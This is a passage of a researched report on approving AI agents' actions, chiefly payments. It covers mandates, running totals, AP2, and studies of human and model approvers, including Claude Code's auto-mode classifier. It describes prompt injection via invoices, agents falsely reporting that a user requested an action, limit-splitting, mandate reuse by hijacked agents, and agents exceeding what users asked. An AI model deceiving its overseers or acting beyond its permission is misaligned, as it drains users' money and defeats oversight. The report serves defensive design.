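Most systems approximate this formula with fixed rules instead of computing it for each action. Each rule misses cases that another rule has to cover.

| Trigger | Reason to ask | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above a limit | The possible loss grows with the amount | Many smaller payments |
| New recipient | A redirected payment usually needs an account the company has never paid | A known account that somebody else now controls |
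| Deletion | The company may be unable to restore the data | Overwriting, which also destroys the old contents |
| Publication or sending outside the company | Nobody can reliably take it back | Internal pages that outsiders can read |
| Change of permissions | It can remove the other limits | Indirect changes, such as adding someone to a group |
| Running total | It catches a series of small actions | One bad action below the limit |

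Kodathala and colleagues' ASU gateway sorts actions into eight classes, including payments, deletions and administrative changes, and its policy sets a default for each tool. The gateway checks every address and account in a request for new recipients, so a blind copy to a stranger triggers a question even if the main recipient is the manager's boss.

### Running totals

A limit on single payments doesn't limit the agent's total spending. If the agent must ask only about payments above 5,000 euros, it can make four payments of 4,800 euros, 19,200 euros in total, without asking. It might do this in a busy week without trying to evade the limit.

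The gateway therefore has to keep a running total of what the agent has done. ASU's default policy counts all of a user's actions except reads. It requires the user's approval again once they pass five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, even if the user has given standing permission. In the scripted trials, every payment split into small pieces went through when the policy had no running total, and adding one blocked them all.

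A ten-minute window mainly limits how fast an agent can spend. An agent that stayed just below 200 dollars in every window could spend almost 28,800 dollars in a day if no other rule stopped it, so a company also needs daily and monthly limits. It needs to set its own thresholds too, because ASU's default would stop every invoice in the example and interrupt an agent that files a dozen documents.

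The total has to cover every session and every agent that spends the same money. Otherwise, each new session would start with a new allowance. The total should also include payments that the bank hasn't completed yet, since two requests that arrive at the same time could each fit within the limit but together exceed it.

### The agent's claim that the user asked

Asking a clerk to confirm a payment can be useful even when she has just typed "pay invoice 77", because the gateway usually receives her instruction through the agent. An agent that has followed an instruction hidden in an invoice may report it as the clerk's request, and the agent may be unable to tell the two apart.

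ASU records whether a user's message or the agent's own plan led to an action, and the card labels this information as reported by the agent and unverified. Kodathala and colleagues don't count questions based on this information as a defence. In one of their scenarios, the agent claimed that a user had asked it to save something to memory. The policy allowed user-requested memory writes without a question, and the attack succeeded under all nine approval modes.

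The gateway can still ask an extra question when the agent reports acting on its own initiative, but it should never skip a question because the agent claims that the user requested the action. To skip one safely, the gateway needs evidence that the agent couldn't have written, such as the clerk's message received directly from her. In aiAuthZ, an earlier design by Kodathala, a gateway on a separate machine provides part of this evidence by tying each user message to an identity. Even a genuine message may not show that the clerk requested the action, because "pay this week's invoices" doesn't mention ACCT-2002.

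### Asking policies in simulation

Kodathala and colleagues also compared policies under an assumed model of fatigue. Each simulated session contained ten tasks, and every question made the approver more likely to approve the next one. Under the middle setting for fatigue, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Policy | Sessions in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ask about nothing | 62% |
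| Ask about everything | 35% |
| Ask only about amounts and new payees | 31% |

The last two policies fail in different ways. When the gateway asked about everything, successful attacks got past a tired approver. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions that nobody had to approve, and about 6 came from attacks that got past the approver. Asking about deletions or outside messages too might reduce the 25 points, but it would tire the approver more.

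These sensitivity results show how the outcome changes with the assumptions. The ranking of the policies changed with the fatigue settings, so the gap between 35% and 31% is no reason to prefer one policy. The simulation better supports the more modest conclusion that asking less often helps only if the remaining questions cover the dangerous actions.

The number of questions in ordinary use also matters. On 97 harmless tasks, the gateway sent an average of 0.75 questions per task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 depending on the kind of work. A manager whose agents complete 40 such tasks a day would face about 30 questions.

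### The terms of a mandate

When the agent pays the same supplier every week, the manager can make one decision for several payments by signing a mandate. For Example Supplies, it might contain these terms:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | The invoice agent, identified by its public key |
| Fixed | The "pay invoice" tool, account ACCT-1001, euros |
| May vary | Amount, up to 5,000 euros; reference text, up to 40 characters |
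| Number of uses | 4 |
| Total | 12,000 euros |
| Expiry | 31 October 2026 |
| Revocation | By the manager or any administrator, acting alone |

The most the agent can spend under this mandate is the smaller of two figures:

min(4 × 5,000, 12,000) = 12,000 euros.

The manager therefore puts 12,000 euros at risk when she signs the mandate, and she should read it more carefully than a card for one invoice. She may well read it less carefully, because no money moves at that point.

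The terms that identify the destination should stay fixed. If the payee's account could vary, the other limits would cap the loss but wouldn't stop the money from going to a thief. Free text needs a limit too, because an agent could use a long reference field to send out confidential data. Ganesan's mandates also list the actions that need fresh approval and state whether the agent may pass its permission to another agent.

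A limit on the number of uses must define what counts as a use. *ActWithin* (2026), a design for limiting wrong payments in batches that a company delegates to an agent, counts settled payments. The payment protocol it discusses counts approvals and presentations. If attempts count, a network failure can use up one of the four allowed payments. If only settled payments count, the agent could start a fifth before the first four have settled. The gateway can avoid both problems by reserving a use when the payment starts and returning it if the bank confirms that the payment failed.

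Expiry protects the company even if nobody notices a problem. Revocation is faster, but somebody has to notice the problem, and every service that accepts the mandate has to check whether it is still valid. A shop that verifies a signature offline will keep accepting a mandate that the manager cancelled an hour ago. A short expiry limits how long this can continue. For the same reason, the company should, where it can, have one gateway check every use of a mandate.

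### The "allow similar" option

ASU offers a small mandate on the approval card. If the manager ticks "allow similar", the gateway builds a standing permission from the payment she is approving, and she signs its digest along with the payment's, using her passkey. Later requests may vary only in the amount, up to a cap, and in text of limited length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses must stay as she approved them. The permission covers one tool in one session, and it has an expiry and limits on the number of uses and the total amount.

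In the trials with simulated approvers, this option helped the attentive approver but raised the careless one's failure rate from 30% to 70%, though each rate comes from only 20 trials.

A standing permission applies one decision, careful or careless, to many later actions. The company could therefore offer it only on a separate page that shows the total at stake, rather than as a tick box beside the button a hurried approver is about to press. Nobody has tested whether this would make people read more carefully. In the fatigue simulation, offering standing permissions had no effect because none of the benchmark's ordinary tasks repeated a similar action.

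### AP2 with the user present

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for purchases from online merchants. Google announced it in September 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an earlier form in which the user signed a free-text goal, such as a shoe model and size. Software can't reliably check a purchase against free text. Version 0.2 instead uses limits that software can evaluate.

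AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a *checkout mandate*, which shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain items, and a *payment mandate*, which shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Either mandate can be *open*, with limits for a future purchase, or *closed*, naming one finished purchase.

When the user is present, she approves the closed mandates directly:

1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
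2. The agent chooses a payment method from those offered by the credential provider, the service that holds the user's payment details.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model may operate.
4. The trusted surface shows her the mandates, authenticates her, for example with a fingerprint, and signs them.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
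6. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor completes the payment.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same digest,

*h* = H(signed checkout),

so a payment mandate for one cart doesn't fit another. This is action binding applied to a shopping cart.

In the fourth step, AP2 also allows the trusted surface to sign with a key that belongs to the agent's provider instead of the user. A merchant that accepts such a signature relies on the provider's word that the user agreed, much as an application that receives a CIBA token relies on the login server. An ordinary online checkout can often replace this flow, according to AP2, because the user approves the final purchase anyway, so mandates matter more when she is away.

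### AP2 with the user absent

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes when the price drops below 100 dollars. She can't approve the final checkout, because it doesn't exist yet. She approves limits instead:

1. The agent tells her what it understands the task to be and drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface shows them to her, authenticates her and signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them.
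3. She leaves.
4. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it fills a cart and the merchant signs the checkout.
5. The agent drafts closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key.
6. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, and the open and closed checkout mandates to the merchant. Each recipient checks the signatures and verifies that the purchase stays within the limits.

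The checkout limits cover the permitted merchants and items. A mandate might call for one pair of shoes, in either of two styles, and one pair of socks. A cart with both styles of shoe or without socks would fail the check. The payment limits can cover the budget, payees, payment instruments, amount range, dates and repeat purchases, according to the payments vendor Eco.

If the merchant can't tell whether the purchase satisfies a limit, it can return the error `unresolved_constraint`. The user then comes back and approves the closed mandates herself. This is a sensible default because the user is asked when the permission is unclear.

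AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The sample mandate in the documentation, for a single pair of limited-edition sneakers from one merchant, lasts an hour. Waiting for a price to drop might take weeks. The agent's key would remain usable throughout, so a low budget matters more for such tasks.

To prevent duplicate purchases, the protocol also forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. A hijacked agent can ignore this rule, and AP2 treats agents as potential attackers, so the services that verify mandates have to detect reuse themselves. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's reference software enforces a cumulative budget only if the developer stores earlier spending and supplies it for each check. Otherwise, two payments can each pass even though together they exceed the budget.

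For now, an open checkout mandate's item list applies to only one checkout. The user can't sign a single shopping list and have the agent split it between two shops, because AP2's designers haven't yet settled how to prevent duplicate orders in that case.

### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a format for proving what a user authorised. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, AP2 defines how the parties create and share a permission, and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it later. Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, records the limits she set, and gives each party only the details it needs. It works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it.

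AP2's mandates also support the last feature, selective disclosure. The signer signs a digest of each hidden field instead of the field itself, with a random value mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents from the digest. The agent later reveals the fields that a recipient needs. For example, a merchant can check that it is on the list of permitted merchants without learning which competitors are also on it.

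Kaushik explains the design but reports no tests of it. Verifiable Intent is meant to let a card issuer examine the user's limits without trusting the agent's or the merchant's logs. That would help in a dispute over whether the agent exceeded those limits, but much less if the user hadn't understood the limits she signed.

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it had received both designs as contributions. Its Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will develop them into specifications. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, covers how people delegate actions to agents more generally. According to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the second group is working on technical extensions, architectural frameworks and best practices, and the payment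 specifications are still in development. The alliance also lists revocation among its aims for agents that sign in on a user's behalf. AP2's documentation was still at version 0.2 on 20 November, the date *ActWithin* gives for the version it used. A company that builds on AP2 now should expect the format to change.

### What a valid signature guarantees

Two analyses looked for weaknesses in AP2, one in the checks that follow a signature and the other in what happens before it.

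In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, the proof tool that Kodathala and colleagues used for ASU. They examined 86 cases in which a payment might not match its authorisation. Of these, 46 reproduced known problems or tested the method, and 40 were new, including 10 in AP2. For each problem they added the missing check to the model and proved that the corrected version had the intended property.

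The researchers found that AP2's software kit checks a payment mandate against the final checkout only if the developer supplies the expected checkout when calling the verification function. When the researchers supplied it, the kit rejected a mismatched mandate. Making this value compulsory would close the gap.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the kit normally compares merchants by a stable identifier, but compares them by name and website if that identifier is empty. They recommend requiring an authenticated identifier.

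In both cases the signature is valid, but there is a gap in what the verifier compares it with. The researchers demonstrated both findings in AP2's software kit, not in a live payment system, where other components might catch the mismatch. They also say their 40 findings aren't a count of vulnerabilities in deployed products.

The other analysis, *Beyond the Mandate*, assumes that these checks work. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) point out that AP2's signatures protect a mandate after signing, but product listings, tool results and messages from other agents shape it beforehand. False information in any of these can lead to a correctly signed mandate for something the user didn't want. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one way of deploying AP2. There was no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and used it to demonstrate all eight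 threats and remedies for them.

The number eight depends on their scoring method, which averages a standard severity score with a score for features of agents, such as autonomy, and then multiplies by 0.97. False information before signing scored

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2,

just above the threshold of 7.0 for high risk. Reuse of a mandate scored 6.3 with one agent and 6.7 with several, just below it. A company shouldn't ignore a threat because it fell on the lower side of that line.

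If every verifier works correctly, valid open and closed mandates prove that an accepted key signed the limits, the named agent signed the purchase, and the purchase is within the limits. They don't prove that the limits match what the user wanted, or that the agent chose well. An agent that pays 99 dollars for the shoes when another permitted merchant charges 70 has obeyed its mandate. The agent also drafts the limits that the user signs, so she has to read them as critically as an approval card. Narrow limits reduce the harm a misled agent can do, even when nobody notices it was misled.

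### European payment law

The EU's rules on strong customer authentication, which require two independent factors for most online payments, also complicate mandates. The dynamic linking rule in Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires the payer to see the amount and the payee while approving. AP2 can meet this requirement when the user is present, because the closed mandates refer to a final checkout. An open mandate for shoes under 100 dollars doesn't fit the rule as written, because the user approves before anyone knows the final price, and perhaps the merchant.

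The regulation allows one approval for a batch of payments, but the authentication code must be specific to the total amount and the named payees. That would suit a manager who approves Friday's list of invoices, but not a mandate whose amounts depend on invoices that haven't arrived.

Banks may also skip strong authentication for online payments of up to 30 euros. They must then track either the total or the number of payments since the payer was last authenticated, and authenticate the payer again once the total exceeds 100 euros or the number exceeds five. The exemption resembles ASU's window but has no time limit, so waiting doesn't restore the allowance. It could cover an agent's small purchases but not the 4,800-euro invoice.

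AP2's signatures don't determine whether the law treats an agent's purchase as the payer's own act. The protocol lets a card issuer or another party require further authentication, which the user completes on a trusted surface such as her banking app. A bank that considers an open mandate insufficient can therefore ask her to authenticate at the moment of payment. A company that wants its agent to buy things overnight should find out beforehand whether its bank will require this.

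## How often do approvers refuse what they should refuse?

A bank that asks the manager to authenticate at the moment of payment gains little if she approves whatever appears on her phone. Most of the results so far came from simulated approvers, who missed bad requests at rates the researchers chose. In 2026 several groups tested real people, who approved many requests they should have refused.

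### Approval rates in coding agents

The best-known usage figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file on a developer's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

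Even a careful approver would approve nearly everything, because most commands are harmless. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. One developer refuses all 5, along with 25 harmless requests. Another refuses 30 harmless requests and none of the dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, so the rate alone can't show how many dangerous requests were approved.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. So the same people seem to refuse an agent more often when they engage with what it proposes. Attention doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a command does.

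Many developers also turn off the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were automatically approved, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files, with some reports in both groups. Because the reports all involve harm, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

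### Experiments with people

Researchers have to plant dangerous requests to measure how often people refuse them. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

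Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with habituation, the tendency to respond less to something seen repeatedly. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If testers who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the decline partly reflects which testers got that far.

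There are two other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells the automatic alternative that did better in the study. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and had little to lose, whereas a finance manager would presumably take more care with her company's money. But even if real stakes tripled the refusal rate, people would still approve 59% of the dangerous commands.

Academic researchers found higher refusal rates under easier conditions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers review 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

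| What the approver saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

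Some of these requests looked harmless in isolation. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and only the file's history reveals the problem. Even with the best interface, volunteers approved 22 of 80 requests of this general kind.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the evidence that organising it helped further is weak. With only 20 people per interface, the adjusted difference between the last two rows could range from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. The better interfaces doubled the time per decision and led people to refuse more harmless requests.

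In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. For the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

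When asked about the seven extra actions, the first group approved 40.3%, the second 46.1% and the third 66.8%. The third group, which wrote its own rules, did worst. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up, and then they usually said yes. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. The extra actions also weren't all harmful. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might welcome.

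The second group was asked ten questions instead of eighteen, and seven of the ten concerned actions nobody had requested. These people still refused no more often than those who had to decide on everything, which counts against the idea that asking fewer questions produces better answers. They may have assumed that the model had already removed the bad requests, but Yan's experiment wasn't designed to test this.

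The next table lists the approval rates. The studies used different tasks and different definitions of a bad request, so the rows aren't a ranking.

| Study and condition | People | How common bad requests were | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1,053 | One per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best interface | 20 | 6 of 12 | 24.2% |
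| Yan, every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |
| Yan, after a model's screening | 44 | 7 of 10 | 46.1% |
| Yan, own standing rules | 35 | About 6 of 11 | 66.8% |

Bad requests would be much rarer in a finance department than in the two academic studies. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when bad requests are rare. Anthropic's study, which placed one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, is the closest to those conditions and has by far the worst result.

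People rarely notice a compromised agent when they aren't asked to approve its actions. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked on realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job applicant, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and 2.7% identified it correctly. In some tasks technical experts were more vulnerable than other people, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. These rates measure noticing, so they can't be compared directly with how often people refuse a prompt, but they suggest that a company shouldn't count on employees to spot a hijacked agent while they are busy with something else.

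### Warnings, notifications and number matching

Researchers had documented habituation long before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar ones. In 2012 Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to permission screens or understood them. Akhawe and Felt later found in a field study that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design, so inattention isn't a fixed human trait. For agents, Li and colleagues conclude that a warning works best if it interrupts the task and takes little effort to check.

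Login notifications have the same weakness. NIST compared them with agents' requests and pointed out that someone who keeps receiving login notifications may eventually accept one. A common remedy is *number matching*, in which the screen where the login began displays a short number that the user must type into her phone to approve. If she didn't start the login, she has no number to type, so she can't approve by reflex.

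Number matching suits agents less well. Someone who gets a login request at three in the morning knows she didn't start it, but the manager did start the invoice agent and expects requests from it all day. If the number is in front of her, she can copy it without reading the payee. Entering it shows that she could see a particular screen, which means very little if the agent controls that screen. A gateway could instead ask her to type the last four digits of the payee's account from the original invoice or the supplier register. That would force her to look at the detail that matters, but it would be tedious for every payment, and none of these studies tested it.

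### More requests, more chances

An agent that can ask repeatedly doesn't need an inattentive approver. If she wrongly accepts each bad request with probability *q*, and her decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* bad requests gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9³ = 27% for three requests and 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% for twenty. The table adds the rates that the experiments measured:

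| Chance of approving one bad request | At least one of 3 | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (illustrative) | 27% | 88% |
| 24.2% (Hossain and colleagues, best interface) | 56% | Over 99% |
| 55.0% (Hossain and colleagues, short description) | 91% | Nearly 100% |
| 86.4% (Anthropic) | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |

Real decisions aren't independent. If the approver tires, *q* rises with each request and the formula understates the risk, but if a strange request makes her suspicious, she may refuse the next one more readily, and the formula then overstates the risk.

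Limiting *n*, the number of attempts, lowers the chance that a bad request gets through. By default, the ASU gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues allows one pending approval card per session and three per user across all sessions. It accepts at most six calls a minute in a session and locks the requester out after three refusals. In their simulation, an agent that kept asking always got a bad request through without these limits, but succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. This roughly matches the formula, which gives 1 − 0.8³ = 49% for three attempts when the approver misses 20% of bad requests.

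The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 39% to 78% under the default policy. The simulation still shows why limits can't solve the problem by themselves: they reduce the number of requests, but the outcome of each remaining request depends on the approver. With an approver as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, even a limit of one request would leave an 86% chance of failure.

Existing software mostly lacks these limits. Kodathala and colleagues could measure request volume in seven of the ten agent frameworks they audited, and none of the seven capped or slowed requests within a single run. In five of them, one turn by the model produced 20 pending approvals. A developer can add limits in a gateway, where the agent can't remove them. A lockout should also alert somebody, because three refusals in a row are a sign that the agent has gone wrong.

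### Language models as approvers

A model is an attractive approver for large numbers of requests because it doesn't get bored. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models from 9 vendors on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. Each model received every request in three forms: the agent's own description, the gateway's card, and the card without the agent's explanation. Over four rounds of questions, the models made 6,120 decisions.

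| | Agent's description | Gateway's card |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Range across the 15 models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

Every model did better with the card, so the source of the text mattered more here than the choice of model. If the agent's description left out an extra recipient, even the best model had no basis for refusing. With the card, the models did worst when the agent had replaced a value with another plausible one, but they still refused 88% of those requests.

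The models refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test. The researchers had used this text in place of real emails and reports, and the card displayed it. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the model refused because the agent seemed to be sending a placeholder instead of the report. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

The researchers wrote all 34 requests themselves, and an adversary who knew which model was approving might do better. The results also don't show that models outperform people, because no person judged the same cards.

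### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic compared a model with people on the same commands. Claude Code's *auto mode* sends many approval requests to a model instead of the user. Since 14 August 2026, it has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, unless users or administrators chose another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

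Anthropic's engineering post describes how it works:

1. Fixed rules allow actions such as reading files and editing them inside the project, where developers can review and reverse the changes.
2. A model called the *classifier* examines riskier actions. It first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision.
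4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do its task.
5. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier to approve an action, and keeps most hostile text out of the classifier's input. The restriction resembles removing the agent's explanation from an approval card.

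In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers refused 143. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and they refused 6 that it allowed. From these figures, the two together would have missed

1,053 − 937 − 6 = 110 commands,

compared with 116 for auto mode alone. Adding an inattentive person to the model would therefore have achieved almost nothing. A person who saw only the hardest cases, and knew why she was seeing them, might do better, but the study didn't test that.

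The engineering post reports a worse result for an earlier version of the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

In the two-stage design, the quick first check missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second check removed most of these false alarms but let more bad actions through. Anthropic wanted few interruptions, but a company that uses a model to screen payments could instead have a person review everything the first check flags.

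Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each one. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with approvals switched off, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, where automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

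### What a model approver can't supply

A model's approval is not evidence that a person was present, however well the model performs. This hardly matters when a coding agent wants to delete a temporary file, but it does when a law or contract requires a person's decision, or when the company may later have to show who agreed to pay 4,800 euros.

A model also can't be held accountable for its mistakes. In Claude Code, the same company's models do the work and check it, so some of their errors may have a common cause.

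When Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that some risky actions would still get through, and it recommended using the feature in isolated environments. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

### Can approval by people scale?

Some developers have concluded that people can't reliably approve agents' actions in large numbers. Anthropic, whose figures are their best evidence, says approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in the middle of other work. It says people click through the prompts or turn them off, so a model that catches 89% of dangerous commands is safer than a person who catches 14%. This argument is persuasive for routine coding, where developers can undo most mistakes.

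Others would reserve human approval for a few serious actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred, and treats human attention as a budget that every request draws on. At 33 seconds per request, the median for the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' study, five requests would take less than three minutes and five hundred would take more than four and a half hours. The results in *Oversight Has a Capacity* come from modelling, so they can't show how people would behave with only five requests a day.

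Hossain and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people decide the cases that monitoring software does not have enough evidence to settle. Their software tracks where an agent's data came from and blocks actions that violate the user's instructions. In tests with two agents and no human approver, it reduced the number of malicious runs that caused harm from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also caused about four in 120 harmless tasks to fail.

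Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that inattention is not a reason to remove people. They think the prompts are badly designed and that better ones would get better decisions. They cite browser warnings about insecure connections, which most users once ignored. They say compliance improved dramatically after researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic.

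They also argue that some decisions need information only the user has. If she tells an agent to "fix this bug", no model, however capable, can work out from those words which files she would mind losing. Their other main objection is that hostile text might mislead the approving model in the same way as the agent.

Anthropic's own results support the first objection. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), which left unclear whether the agent could overwrite the project's history. The second objection is weaker against auto mode, because the classifier isn't given the files and web pages where hostile text usually appears.

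Wang and colleagues' argument from industry practice has weakened since April 2026, when they found that all 21 production systems they examined kept people involved in security decisions and that none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Four months later, a model became the default approver for most Claude Code users. People still set the limits and receive the cases the model can't resolve, but a developer may now go through a whole session without approving anything.

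The disagreement is partly about whether people would pay attention to better questions. Hossain and colleagues more than halved bad approvals by changing what people saw, which supports Wang and colleagues' position. Yan's second group still approved 46.1% of the extra actions after a model had screened out easy ones, which suggests that asking fewer questions may not be enough. Wang and colleagues would also move some questions to the start of a task, when the user is already thinking about what she wants. That looks promising, given the 39% rejection rate for plans.

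For the invoice agent, the evidence favours dividing approvals between automated checks and the manager. Fixed rules and a model can handle reading, filing and drafting, where mistakes aren't serious and a person's reflexive "yes" adds little. The manager should decide on new payees and large payments, with a strict limit on how many requests she receives. Even if she did as well as the volunteers with the best interface, she would approve about a quarter of the requests she should refuse. The company should therefore also cap the agent's spending so that it can afford the bad payments she approves.
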